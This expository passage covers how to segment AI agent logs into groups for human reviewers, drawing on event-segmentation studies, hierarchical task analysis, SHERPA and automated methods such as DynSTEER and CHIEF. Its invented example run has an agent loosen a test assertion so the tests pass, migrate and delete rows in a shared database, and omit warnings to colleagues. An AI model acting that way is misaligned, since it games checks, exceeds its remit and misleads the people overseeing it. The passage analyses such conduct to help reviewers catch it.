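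Single changes are too common to be useful boundaries. *Time-resolved aperiodic dynamics in event segmentation in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* gives counts for the film *The Red Balloon*, using a version of the same coding with nine types of change. Of the film's 978 two-second intervals, 466 contained at least one change, so a rule that cut at every change would produce a boundary about every four seconds. Only 86 intervals contained three or more changes. Lee and Chen note that people are more likely to mark a boundary when more features of the situation change at once, so a program could cut only where several change together.

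The problem is worse in an agent's log. In the invented run, the file or system that the agent is using changes at nearly all of the 23 gaps between actions. The clearest exceptions are between actions 10 and 11 and between 16 and 17, where the agent reads a file and then edits it. Starting a new group at every such change would leave most actions in groups of their own. The gap after action 20 is a better place to start one because the goal also changes there, from cleaning up to delivering the fix.

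### How the observer's purpose alters the boundaries

How people divide an activity depends on their purpose and what they already know. Mura and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants who had to learn the material marked fewer boundaries. In related work, children who received relevant information beforehand marked larger units than novices. A reviewer who knows the project may therefore want larger groups than one who is new to it.

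The wording of the task can also affect where people mark boundaries. In one study that Tınaz and Ünal discuss, French and German speakers watched scenes of movement and pressed a button when they perceived a change. The French speakers more often marked an extra boundary when the movement changed direction. French speakers normally use a new verb for each stretch of a path, while German speakers can describe the whole path with one. Tınaz and Ünal suspect that the participants were silently putting the scenes into words to decide what counted as "a change". They tested speakers of Turkish, which resembles French in this respect, with still images instead of the button task. Adults and children paid similar attention to scenes with and without a change of direction, although the adults described the two kinds of scene differently.

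The study closest to the work of designing a display is the one by Mura and colleagues, who had people write instructions. Twenty students used a program called IBES to divide the films of the laptop and the pump into steps for a manual. They could take as long as they liked and revise their choices. Other students simply marked coarse and fine boundaries while watching. The average numbers of units were:

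| Film | Coarse units | Steps in the instructions | Fine units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a laptop's memory (1 min 12 s) | 4.6 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| Assembling a pump (3 min 16 s) | 6.1 | 11.0 | 18.1 |

People who had to explain the task chose a level of detail between the coarse and fine divisions. Each coarse boundary had a matching step, and the remaining steps matched fine boundaries. The number of steps varied a lot between writers, from 2 to 13 for the laptop. Some wrote "close the cover" where others had one step for putting the cover on and another for fastening its screws. The comparison relies on charts and two raters' judgment, and only 10 or 12 people marked the boundaries in each film, so the averages are rough.

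Some viewers treated putting down a tool as a separate fine unit, but none of the writers gave it a step, because someone assembling a pump doesn't need to be told to do it. A reviewer might need that kind of detail. In the invented run, the agent deleted rows from a shared database while tidying up at action 19. A summary that explained how to fix the date test could reasonably omit the tidying, including the deletion.

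### Boundaries and memory

Reviewers have to remember earlier parts of a run as they read later ones, and boundaries appear to affect how well they remember. Pitts and colleagues report that people with higher segmentation agreement scores tend to recall more of what they saw. Sargent, Zacks and colleagues (2013), in *Event segmentation ability uniquely predicts event memory*, found that this relationship remained after they accounted for other mental abilities.

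Some experiments have tested whether better boundaries cause better memory, which a correlation between people cannot show. Flores, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Event Segmentation Improves Event Memory up to One Month Later*, found that dividing an activity into events helped people remember it. Pitts and colleagues cite another experiment in which cues that made boundaries more noticeable also improved memory. That result is especially relevant to displays, where the reviewer sees boundaries that someone else has chosen.

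*Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information* describes an experiment with shortened films. People who saw only the moments around event boundaries remembered as much as people who saw the whole film, while those who saw only the moments in between remembered significantly less. A designer who can show only a few actions from each group might therefore prioritize those at its beginning and end. This would let reviewers follow the story of a run, but a fault could just as well be in the middle of a group.

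Zacks notes that people often find it harder to retrieve information from the previous event after a boundary, which could hinder a reviewer tracing how a mistake spreads. A reviewer who reads about the loosened assertion at action 14 in one group and the pull request at action 23 in another has to connect the two across at least one boundary. A link from the later action to the earlier one would reduce the need to remember the earlier one.

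### Whether language models find the same boundaries

Having twenty people mark the event boundaries in every agent run would be impractical, but a language model could do it if its boundaries resembled theirs. Michelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, to copy a story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began.

GPT-3 found too many events, with 88 in a story where the human consensus had 43 and 139 in one where the consensus had 30. When the researchers asked for "long" events, it found 59 and 76. The researchers measured the distance between two segmentations as the share of sentence endings on which the segmentations disagreed. For the seven-minute story, GPT-3's average distance from the consensus was 0.261, slightly less than the 0.281 for individual listeners on a first hearing.

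That comparison is weaker evidence for GPT-3 than it seems, because a segmentation can get a low distance by marking very few boundaries. The reported distances imply that the story had 94 sentence endings, 19 of them consensus boundaries. A segmentation with no boundaries would disagree with the consensus at those 19 places and have a distance of 0.20, which is lower than both GPT-3's and the average listener's. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers shuffled the sentences. GPT-3's boundaries were closer to the consensus than chance would explain.

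*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure and newer models. Twenty people read three extracts of about 1,500 words from *Born a Crime*, the comedian Trevor Noah's memoir, and drew a line wherever one large event ended and another began. The researchers gave similar instructions to GPT-4 and to LLaMA 3.0, a Meta model that anyone can download. They ran each model 20 times per extract at three temperature settings, which control how random the output is. They calculated agreement by correlation, treating each word as a bin.

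At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4 marked about as many boundaries as the readers did. Individual readers appeared to agree better with GPT-4's average than with the other readers' average. For a more formal comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the readers into two groups of ten. One group's boundaries matched those of ten GPT-4 runs more often than they matched the other group's. Most of the boundaries that GPT-4 shared with readers were ones that many readers had marked. LLaMA 3.0 marked too many boundaries at every temperature, and its boundaries matched those of a group of readers less well than another group's did.

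GPT-4's runs at the lowest temperature also agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence of quality, because repeated runs with little randomness will give similar answers whether the answers are good or bad. Both models are old as of late 2026, so the results are better evidence that models can do the task than of how well a current model would do it.

In a final check in the same study, eleven new readers received the extracts with red lines already in place, some at GPT-4's boundaries and others in the middle of events. The readers said whether each line marked a true boundary and how sure they were, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). Ratings for GPT-4's boundaries were well above zero. Ratings for the misplaced lines averaged about zero, so the readers as a group did not reject them. People who see a finished grouping may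 accept lines they would not have drawn, and a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a grouping is good.

### Watching a film and looking for faults

The people in these experiments were trying to follow a film or a story, whereas a reviewer is trying to find out whether something went wrong. Reviewers can also search, skip and go back, while most of the viewers had to press a button as the film ran. Lee and Chen came closer to a reviewer's situation by letting people watch each film as often as they liked, but still asked them to identify only meaningful changes in the scene.

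The difference in purpose matters because people may not mark a boundary where a fault occurs. In action 14, the agent loosened the assertion between two test runs. All three actions serve the goal of getting the tests to pass, so someone reading the run as a story would have little reason to mark a boundary there. A display that followed people's natural boundaries could easily put the edit inside a group called "get the tests passing", where it would look like ordinary progress.

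Missing actions may be harder still to notice. *Attentional profiles linked to event segmentation are robust to missing information* cites an early experiment by Newtson and a colleague in which viewers took longer to detect a cut in a film when the missing footage came from within an event than when it came from a boundary between events. *Seeing the unseen?*, a study of how football referees, players and novices mentally fill in a moment they did not see, argues that one missing moment does not automatically make people perceive a new event, because enough of their other predictions still come true. A reviewer who reads that an agent edited a file, committed the change and opened a pull request may similarly assume that it ran the tests in between.

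## Grouping by subgoal with hierarchical task analysis

An agent's log does not list subgoals, so grouping actions by subgoal starts with identifying them. Ergonomists, who study how people work with equipment, have a method for this called hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into subgoals, with plans for when to pursue each one. John Annett and K. D. Duncan described it in 1967 and published a fuller account with two colleagues in 1971. They developed it to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. According to Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006), ergonomists have since used it to design interfaces, divide work between people and machines, predict errors and assess workload.

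### Goals, operations and plans

Older methods, such as time-and-motion studies, started from a list of the worker's activities. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) explains why he and his colleagues started from goals instead. In complex work, people reach the same goal by different routes, so a list of actions can mislead a reader who does not know what each action was for. Agents also vary their routes, and another run of the invented task might not use a database at all.

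Annett recommends stating a goal as a condition that someone can check. "The original date test passes" is such a condition, whereas "work on the date test" only names an activity.

The basic unit of the analysis is an operation, which consists of a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been reached. In the classic example, a carpenter checks whether a nail is flush with the wood, hammers if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. In the invented run, the missing package at action 6 is the input to an operation. The action is editing requirements.txt and installing packages, at actions 7 and 8. The feedback comes from the test run at action 9, where the error about the package no longer appears.

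An analyst can divide an operation into smaller ones, and then divide those. At each step, the parts should not overlap, and together they should cover everything the larger goal requires. The analyst also writes a plan for each division. Some plans are fixed sequences, some are rules for choosing ("if x is the case, do this"), and others require a person to pursue two goals at once.

Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout by the ergonomist Andrew Shepherd. It divides the job into five operations, with this plan:

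1. Set the till, at the start of a shift
2. Deal with purchases, when a customer arrives
3. Complete the till operations, at the end of the shift
4. Clean the conveyor, if there is a spillage
5. Refer to a supervisor, if a problem arises that the operator cannot deal with

Shepherd divided the second operation into six parts. One of them, pricing the items, has four parts of its own, including entering the price, which an operator can do with a bar code, by hand or in other ways. He did not divide "refer to a supervisor" any further. The purpose of the analysis was to find where staff needed training. They needed it for entering prices, because operators were slow to identify goods without bar codes.

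### The rule for when to stop

An analyst could keep dividing operations down to single finger movements. Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost (P × C) is acceptably low. This focuses the analyst's effort on the parts of a task where a failure matters most.

A team might apply it to the invented task before the agent starts, as in this example with invented figures. The team measures loss in hours of repair work and accepts an expected loss of up to 0.25 hours (15 minutes) on any one part.

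| Subgoal | P | C (hours) | P × C (hours) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | Stop |
| Correct the parser | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | Divide |
| Get the tests running | 0.10 | 15 | 1.50 | Divide |
| Part of the above: install missing packages | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | Stop |
| Part of the above: give the tests a database | 0.04 | 36 | 1.44 | Divide |

The agent is less likely to fail at setting up a database than at installing packages, but a broken shared database would waste many colleagues' time. The team therefore divides the database work further, perhaps into choosing a database, preparing it and undoing the changes afterwards. If every run had its own disposable database, a failure might waste only one hour. Multiplying that hour by the probability of failure would give 0.04, and the team could stop dividing the work.

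The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and Annett acknowledges that analysts often have no data. If the team had put the chance of a database failure at 0.004 instead of 0.04, the product would have been 0.144 and the team would have stopped too early. Broad categories make estimating easier but can leave it unclear whether to stop. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons sorted the possible errors in a hand operation into four probability bands, one of which ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With a cost of 36 hours, the team's cut-off would be 1 in 144, which is inside that band.

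After a run, the team can replace some guesses with facts. They can see from the log that the agent ran a migration on the shared database, so they only have to estimate whether it did any harm. The updated product could then determine which parts of the run a display shows in detail.

Programs that plan an agent's work usually stop dividing tasks for a different reason. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that does household tasks in a text game. A planner breaks each task into subgoals, up to a maximum number of levels, and stops dividing a subgoal once a single permitted move, such as picking up an object, can achieve it. This rule produces steps the agent can carry out, but it doesn't depend on how much harm a move could do. A reviewer who copied the planner's hierarchy would get as much detail about reading a file as about altering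 a shared database.

### Adding error types with SHERPA

Hierarchical task analysis identifies where a failure would matter, but it does not include a list of ways to fail. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which D. E. Embrey presented in 1986, adds one. Harris, Stanton and colleagues, in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, describe the procedure:

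1. Carry out a hierarchical task analysis.
2. Class each of the lowest operations as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication.
3. Go through the errors listed for that class and keep the ones that could credibly happen.
4. For each of those errors, record the consequence and any later step at which the person could recover from it.
5. Rate its probability and criticality, and suggest a remedy.

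*Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* gives the full list of 24 error types for a procedure on the windpipe. Ten are errors of action, such as doing the right thing to the wrong object. Four of the five classes explicitly include an omission or a failure to obtain or pass on information, and a retrieval can fail in the same way.

One row of Harris and colleagues' analysis covers a pilot who has to enter a new airspeed and might turn the heading knob by mistake. The autopilot would then try to steer towards the compass heading with the same number as the intended speed. Harris and colleagues rate this error as medium in probability and high in criticality, and suggest clearer labels and more space between the knobs. In a survey of 46 pilots, 78.3% said they had made this mistake.

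Applied to the invented task, the same list gives a reviewer specific things to look for:

| Lowest operation | Class | Error to look for | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a database for the tests | Selection | Wrong selection | Action 11 selects the one the whole team uses |
| Reverse the changes to the database | Action | Omission | No action reverses the migration at action 12 |
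| Check that dates are correct | Check | Wrong check on the right object | Actions 15 and 18 use the loosened assertion |
| Report changes outside the project | Communication | Information not communicated | The log has no warning to colleagues before the migration |

The list is useful only if someone writes these operations down. If the analysis stopped at "get the tests running", it would have no separate line for reversing the migration, and the reviewer could easily overlook that nobody did it.

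### How well analysts agree, and how many errors they predict

If two analysts divide the same task differently, reviewers will see different groups for the same run. Stanton and Young tested the reliability of ten ergonomic methods, including hierarchical task analysis and SHERPA, in *What price ergonomics?*. They trained eight people in each method, had them analyse a car radio, and compared their predictions with the behaviour of 30 people who used it. The reliability correlation, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, was 0.226 for hierarchical task analysis, 0.392 for SHERPA, and 0.916 for a method that predicts how long a series of button presses will take.

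*A Guide to Methodology in Ergonomics* (Stanton and Young, 1999) explains that these correlations compare each analyst's first attempt with the same analyst's second. They therefore show that novices had trouble repeating their own task analyses. To measure agreement between analysts, Stanton and Young used kurtosis, which describes how tightly a set of results clusters. SHERPA met their standard for agreement, but hierarchical task analysis did not. However, kurtosis is an indirect measure and cannot show whether two people drew the same hierarchy.

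Beginners find the hierarchy difficult to construct. Annett describes an experiment by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000) in which students learned the main features of the method and then analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea. They did poorly overall and had particular trouble constructing an adequate hierarchy. A second group with better training did better but still had problems. Experienced analysts also skip parts of the method. Annett cites a survey of task analyses in which only half specified a stopping rule.

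The evidence on predicting errors is more encouraging, but it mostly begins after the hardest part is over. Harris and colleagues gave eight engineering graduates a finished task analysis of an automatic landing, so the experiment tested SHERPA and not the ability to divide a task. The graduates predicted errors on two occasions four weeks apart. The researchers compared the predictions with errors that the 46 pilots reported, and scored each analyst with a sensitivity index:

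sensitivity = (share of real errors predicted + 1 − share of other possible errors wrongly predicted) ÷ 2

Random guessing would score about 0.5. On the first occasion, one analyst predicted 71 of 103 real errors (0.69) and wrongly predicted 66 of 269 others (0.25), for a score of 0.72. The average score was 0.68 on the first occasion and 0.71 on the second.

Pooling the eight analysts' predictions appeared to work much better. Together they predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that pilots reported, with four false alarms. So few false alarms are hard to reconcile with the individual results, because each analyst raised between 27 and 116, and merging the lists cannot remove any. Harris and colleagues may have counted the pooled errors differently, but they do not explain the gap. They also drew many of the survey questions from the same task analysis that the graduates used, so the survey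 was more likely to pick up errors that the analysis had already made visible.

SHERPA also did better in an experiment that had an independent record of errors. In Stanton and Baber's *Error by design*, observers watched 75 purchases from a vending machine and recorded nine types of error. Students who used SHERPA predicted more of the nine than students who had only been taught about human error in general. They also predicted many errors that never happened, which Stanton and Baber attribute to novices' preference for being safe. The students again received a finished task analysis. Their predictions were moderately consistent over time, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.6.

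Experts may do better. In an earlier study that Stanton and Baber describe, an expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error in buying a London Underground ticket, and nine of them occurred. The study had only two analysts.

A reviewer has to check each false alarm against the log. If a task has 12 lowest-level operations and all of them are actions, SHERPA's ten errors per action produce 120 possible errors to check, so a team would need the P × C rule to decide which to check. A shorter list of errors written for agents might also help. In a later comparison, Stanton and colleagues found that a method designed for aviation predicted pilots' errors more accurately than general-purpose methods.

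None of these studies used an agent's log. Ergonomists also seldom test their methods. More than 15 years after the first call for such tests, Stanton reviewed newer books on ergonomic methods and found that little had changed. The figures are a reason to have a second person check any division into subgoals, but we can't tell from them how much two reviewers of an agent run would disagree.

### Starting from the task or from the log

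Ergonomists usually analyse work that people will do many times, whereas a reviewer has one finished run. The reviewer can apply the method by dividing the task into subgoals before reading the log, then assigning each action to one of them. Alternatively, the reviewer or a program can read the actions and infer which subgoals the agent was pursuing.

Surgeons have used both approaches. *The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)* assessed basic skills in robotic surgery. The researchers agreed a hierarchy for each exercise with two specialists, dividing the exercise into four stages and then into smaller tasks. In *Constructing hierarchical task analysis in surgery*, Sarker, Chang and colleagues worked from 130 video recordings of operations and procedures by 37 expert surgeons.

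The choice matters most when the agent has failed to do something. In the earlier case, the developer also wanted an entry in the project's list of changes. A reviewer who starts from the task writes "the list of changes has an entry for this fix" as a subgoal. After the reviewer has assigned all 24 actions, that subgoal has none, and the display can show it as an empty group to point out the missing work.

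If a reviewer infers the subgoals from the actions in the log, each subgoal will have at least one action in its group. No group will be empty, however much of the task the agent skipped.

Sarker and colleagues' approach suggests a partial solution to this: subgoals could be inferred from many earlier runs of the same kind of task and used to review a new one. If most of those runs updated the list of changes, the reviewer would have that subgoal before opening the new log. This works for routine tasks but not for a requirement unique to the current task.

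A group can be empty without anything having gone wrong. Annett calls a goal latent when the conditions for pursuing it have not arisen. For example, a checkout operator doesn't need to clean the conveyor if nobody has spilled anything. A reviewer can use the plan to tell a latent goal from a neglected one. If the plan for the invented task included "if a package is missing, install it", an empty group for installing packages would be fine in a run where every package was already there. HPOG's *What is Task Analysis*, a fact sheet for the oil and gas industry, recommends examining how plans can fail as well as how individual steps can, including the possibility that someone never carries out the plan.

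A group can also contain actions even though the agent didn't reach the subgoal. If the agent had opened the list of changes and closed it without adding an entry, the group would still contain one action. The reviewer therefore still has to check the condition that the subgoal describes. A list of these conditions can also serve as a checklist of requirements, a format that researchers have tried with reviewers.

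Starting from the task has two disadvantages. First, the reviewer may expect a particular route and mistake a different one for a failure. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* cites evidence that evaluations based on fixed rules often penalise agents for taking valid routes that the evaluators had not anticipated. Stating subgoals as conditions reduces this risk, because a condition such as "the tests have a database to run against" does not specify how the agent should provide the database.

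Some actions will also not fit any subgoal on the list. Annett's rule that the parts should be exhaustive requires them to cover the goal, but not everything the agent did. The display needs an extra group for actions that the task did not call for, because forcing them into the nearest subgoal would hide them. Reviewers should look at that group early, since unrequested changes are likely to end up there.

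### The invented run in five groups

A reviewer who had read the log of the invented run could reasonably divide its 24 actions like this:

| Subgoal | Actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | 1–4 | 4 |
| Correct the parser | 5, 16–18 | 4 |
| Get the tests running | 6–13 | 8 |
| Make the tests pass | 14–15 | 2 |
| Clean up and hand over | 19–24 | 6 |

Each action belongs to exactly one group, and four of the groups consist of consecutive actions. "Correct the parser" is split, with ten other actions between its edits at actions 5 and 16. Putting both edits in one group helps a reviewer check whether the parser is now right. The display should still show the gap, because the agent loosened the assertion during it, which makes the test run at action 18 poor evidence that the second edit is correct.

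A common representation of an agent's plan doesn't allow this kind of group. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a plan as an ordered list of subgoals, each of which the agent turns into a sequence of actions on a website. A display based on the assumption that the agent finishes each subgoal before starting the next would have to either show the two edits as separate groups or include the ten actions between them under "correct the parser".

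The migration is in the largest group, "get the tests running". The label sounds like routine preparation, and most of the actions in the group are routine (running tests, installing a package and reading a settings file), so a reviewer in a hurry has little reason to open it. The deletion at action 19 is also easy to miss under "clean up and hand over". Both actions changed the same database, but they are in different groups, so a reviewer who finds one may not connect it with the other.

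The P × C rule partly solves this problem. A team that had made the estimates above would have split "get the tests running" into installing the package (actions 6 to 8) and giving the tests a database (actions 9 to 13), so the word "database" would at least have appeared on the screen.

Some actions serve two subgoals. The test run at action 13 shows that the tests can now reach a database, which completes "get the tests running". It also shows that two tests fail, which is why the agent makes its next change. In Annett's terms, the result is the feedback for one operation and the input to another. The table puts action 13 in the earlier group, but a display could show it in both, and the group sizes would then add up to 25. The display should mark the repeated action, or a reviewer may think the agent ran the tests twice.

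### Judging an action by its purpose

The main argument for grouping by subgoal is that a reviewer often needs to know an action's purpose to judge it. The agent's edit to a test at action 14 was a fault because the task was to correct the code. The same edit might have been right if the developer had asked the agent to update an outdated test.

The wording of the subgoal affects whether a reviewer notices that action 14 altered a test. The agent achieved the subgoal "make the tests pass", but action 14 is plainly out of place if the subgoal is "parser.py interprets dates correctly, as the original tests require". The first wording describes what the agent seems to have been trying to do, while the second comes from the developer's request. A reviewer who takes subgoals from the agent's plan or commentary risks judging the run by the agent's standard. Annett suggests asking what objective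 evidence would show that a goal has been reached, and a test that the agent has just altered is weak evidence.

Subgoals also make it easier to judge whether an action was necessary. The agent needed a database to run the tests, but it did not have to be the one the whole team used. A reviewer who knows the purpose of an action can ask whether a safer action would have achieved it equally well.

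The main argument against grouping by subgoal is that a subgoal is an intention, and an action can have effects that nobody intended. The agent might have had a good reason to run the migration and still have broken a colleague's work. The label "Give the tests a database" would be accurate whether the migration affected one person or fifty. Of all faults, side effects are therefore the most likely to be hidden by subgoal labels, especially when the agent caused them while doing something useful.

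A designer can reduce the problem by adding the effect to the label, as in "get the tests running (changed the structure of the shared staging database)". To write that label, someone has to find out what the actions changed as well as what they were for.

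## Recovering subgoals from a log automatically

Few reviewers have time to write a hierarchical task analysis for every run, so software needs to propose the subgoals. It can copy them from the agent's plan, infer them from the log, or derive them from the task before the agent starts.

### Using the agent's plan

An agent's plan is the easiest source of subgoals, because the agent has already written the labels, but many runs don't have one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recovered a plan from only 2,646 (48%) of the 5,475 SWE-chat sessions in which an agent used a tool.

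Other sessions have more than one plan. In 535 of them, the agent kept a task list and also described its next steps in prose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two with F1, a score that is 1 if two lists match completely and 0 if they have nothing in common:

F1 = 2 × matching items ÷ (items in the first list + items in the second list)

The average F1 was only 0.275. Two sensible plans can score this low, as an example from the invented run shows. At the start, the agent might list three tasks: fix the date test, run the tests and open a pull request. After the database error at action 9, it might plan to read the settings, connect to the staging database, run a migration and run the tests. Only "run the tests" is in both plans, so F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.29.

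Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain the disagreement in the same way. An agent typically writes its task list early and divides the work the way the user's request does. Its prose plans tend to come after it has read some code and to cover only the next few steps. The low score therefore doesn't mean either plan is wrong. A designer could use the task list for large groups and the prose plans for smaller groups inside them.

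Software can also mistake other text for a plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 planned steps that a language model had extracted and found that the agent had not stated 33 of them as intentions. Some came from a description of a fix, and others from a plan that the agent described but did not propose to follow. In a review display, such a step could appear as an empty group and suggest that the agent had skipped work. The display could also fail to show work that the agent did skip, because a requirement it overlooked from the start will not be in its plan.

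Some systems record subgoals as they work, so there is no need to extract them afterwards. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a planner model sets each subgoal and an actor model chooses actions to achieve it. The actions between one subgoal and the next form a group, and the subgoal serves as its label. The label can be misleading because the actor may not keep to the subgoal, as happened in 31.1% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues analysed.

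### Asking a language model to divide the log

If there is no usable plan, a language model can read the log and propose groups. Without constraints, it might skip or reorder actions, so recent methods restrict its answer. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a task and a log and asks for subtasks, each with a range of steps. Each range must be continuous, and together the ranges must cover every step without overlapping. The model drafts the subtasks, checks each range against the log and revises them. It also receives two solved examples of similar tasks, which the software picks from a collection of 198.

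Li and colleagues impose a similar restriction when they turn recorded runs into training data. A model divides each run into subgoals but must keep the recorded sequence of actions, and the researchers check the result against the original run.

The model also needs a rule for where to split the log. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it starts a new segment at each step where the agent makes or revises a plan. One log had four segments. In the first, the agents tried to find a web page by scrolling, and in the second they used a calendar instead. Each attempt contained its own mistakes, so separating them made the log easier to analyse.

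A looser rule is to start a new segment whenever the objective changes. This comes closer to grouping by subgoal, because an agent can change its objective without announcing a new plan. In the invented run, the rule would start a new segment after action 5, when the agent stops correcting the parser and starts trying to get the tests running.

Requiring continuous ranges that don't overlap rules out scattered groups such as "correct the parser" (actions 5 and 16 to 18). A designer can allow such groups by letting segments share a label. The model would return six segments (1–4, 5, 6–13, 14–15, 16–18 and 19–24) and give the second and fifth the same label. The display could then group those two while still showing the gap between them.

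Wang and colleagues have the model revise any subtask that does not match the log. This helps to remove subtasks the model made up, but it would also tend to remove any that the agent should have done and didn't.

### Deriving milestones from the task

Software can also start from the task, as a human analyst can, so that skipped work stays visible. *MobileWeave* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, does this with a separate check for each subgoal. If a required subgoal is missing and the agent has moved on to later steps, fixed rules rather than a language model classify the failure as an omission. But someone has to define the checks for each kind of task.

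Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, generate the subgoals automatically and call them milestones. Their method has five steps:

1. Before the run, a language model reads the task, the list of available tools and some information about the starting state. It then writes several candidate plans, usually six.
2. A program rejects any plan that names a tool that doesn't exist, puts milestones in a circular order or uses a value before an earlier milestone has produced it.
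3. The program keeps each milestone that appears in more than half of the remaining plans. It decides which milestones must precede others in a similar way.
4. During the run, the program marks a milestone as reached when an action satisfies its condition and the agent has already reached every milestone that must come before it.
5. The program collects the actions leading up to that milestone, called its evidence window, and judges them together.

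Suppose that five candidate plans for the invented task pass the checks, so a milestone needs three votes. All five plans include reproducing the failure (A), editing parser.py (B), passing the tests (D) and opening the pull request (E). Three include connecting the tests to a database (C). Only two include adding an entry to the project's list of changes, so the program drops that milestone. The others form this graph:

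```
             ┌──> B ──┐
start ──> A ─┤        ├──> D ──> E
             └──> C ──┘
```

The agent can do B and C in either order but needs both before D. A vote corrects only the mistakes that a minority of plans make. If the developer had asked for an entry in the list of changes, the vote would have removed the milestone that could show the entry was missing.

An evidence window begins at the nearest earlier milestone that lies on every path from the start to the new one. For D, that milestone is A, because one path goes through B and the other through C. The windows for the invented run would be:

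| Milestone | Reached at action | Evidence window |
|---|---|---|
| A: Failure reproduced | 4 | 1–4 |
| B: parser.py edited | 5 | 4–5 |
| C: Tests connected to a database | 13 | 4–13 |
| D: Tests pass | 15 | 4–15 |
| E: Pull request open | 23 | 15–23 |

Windows can overlap under Shi and colleagues' formula, although they write that the windows separate independent branches cleanly. In this run of 24 actions, the windows contain 37 entries in total, with action 5 in three windows and action 24 in none. Overlap helps a judge, who needs both the parser edit and the loosened assertion to decide whether the agent really reached D. A display that used these windows as groups would have to mark the repeated actions and add a group for action 24.

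The generated milestones covered 81.9% of the tool operations in the milestones that experts wrote for ToolSandbox, a set of tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The method also lists actions that the agent must never take, such as an irreversible deletion. This list covered only 75.3% of the experts' entries, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about the rest.

### What DynSTEER gained

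Shi and colleagues designed the method to compare models, so they mainly measured how clearly it separated four of them. Their score rises when the models' average marks are further apart and when more pairs of models differ by over one point out of 100. Marking each run in stages instead of as a whole raised this score by 85.2% on ToolSandbox and 164.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects.

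Wider separation does not show that the marks are more accurate. On SWE-bench Pro, the two methods ranked the models in opposite order in two of the six pairs, and the comparison used only 39 tasks. In a test on 100 ToolSandbox tasks, about four-fifths of the gain in separation depended on a rule for stopping hopeless runs early. The separation score was 0.0228 for whole runs, 0.0528 for the full method, and 0.0286 for the method without that rule.

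The rule stopped a run after a forbidden action, persistently poor marks or a long stretch without progress. It would have saved 17.74% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox and 8.40% on SWE-bench Pro. Shi and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying finished runs, and they included steps saved by stopping runs that might have recovered.

Scoring a run in stages could show a reviewer which part went badly. In one ToolSandbox run, an agent had to set a reminder and succeeded only after four mistaken tool calls. The run got full marks when evaluated as a whole, but when evaluated in stages it scored 0.897 out of 1 for one stage and 0.272 for the next.

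### Searching failed runs from the top down

Better evidence on finding faults comes from Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of agent teams failing their tasks. For each log, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Teams assembled by software produced 126 of the logs, none longer than ten turns. The other 58, the "hand-crafted" logs, come from Magentic-One, a fixed team in which an orchestrator instructs specialists such as a web surfer. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), these average 52 turns and the longest has 130.

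Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, divides each log into subtasks with the prompt for continuous ranges and adds links to show where one step depends on another. For every subtask, a language model writes a goal, preconditions, the evidence to examine and acceptance criteria, which are conditions for deciding whether the subtask succeeded. CHIEF then searches from the top down:

1. Starting with the last subtask, it compares what each one produced with its goal and acceptance criteria.
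2. In each subtask that falls short, it compares what each agent did with the preconditions and key evidence.
3. It examines the individual steps of the agents that look suspect.

A final stage chooses one step to blame. It rules out steps that only carried forward an earlier error, and errors that a later step corrected. In one log, the orchestrator relayed a limit of a five-minute walk at step 14, the web surfer ignored it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. If the acceptance criteria mentioned the limit, they would lead the search to the subtask where the web surfer ignored it.

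The search saves effort by skipping successful subtasks, so the wording of a criterion matters, as does the wording of a subgoal. In the invented run, the criterion "the tests pass" would cause the search to skip the subtask containing the loosened assertion.

Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF with some parts removed. On the hand-crafted logs, it found the decisive error and the responsible agent this often:

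| Method | Exact step | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 5.17% | 50.00% |
| Subtasks and links only | 18.96% | 37.93% |
| Subtasks and links, with top-down search | 22.41% | 51.72% |
| Subtasks and links, with the final stage | 22.41% | 50.00% |
| Full method | 29.31% | 77.59% |

With structure added (the second row), the model found the exact faulty step in 11 of the 58 hand-crafted logs, up from 3 in the first row, but it identified the agent at fault in only 22, down from 29. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra detail overloaded the model when it had no procedure for using that detail. On the short logs, structure alone improved both measures. Even the full method missed the exact step in 41 of the 58 hand-crafted logs.

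These tests also gave the model the correct answer to the task, which a reviewer often won't have. Without that answer, the full method found the exact step just as often and identified the responsible agent in 72.41% of the hand-crafted logs.

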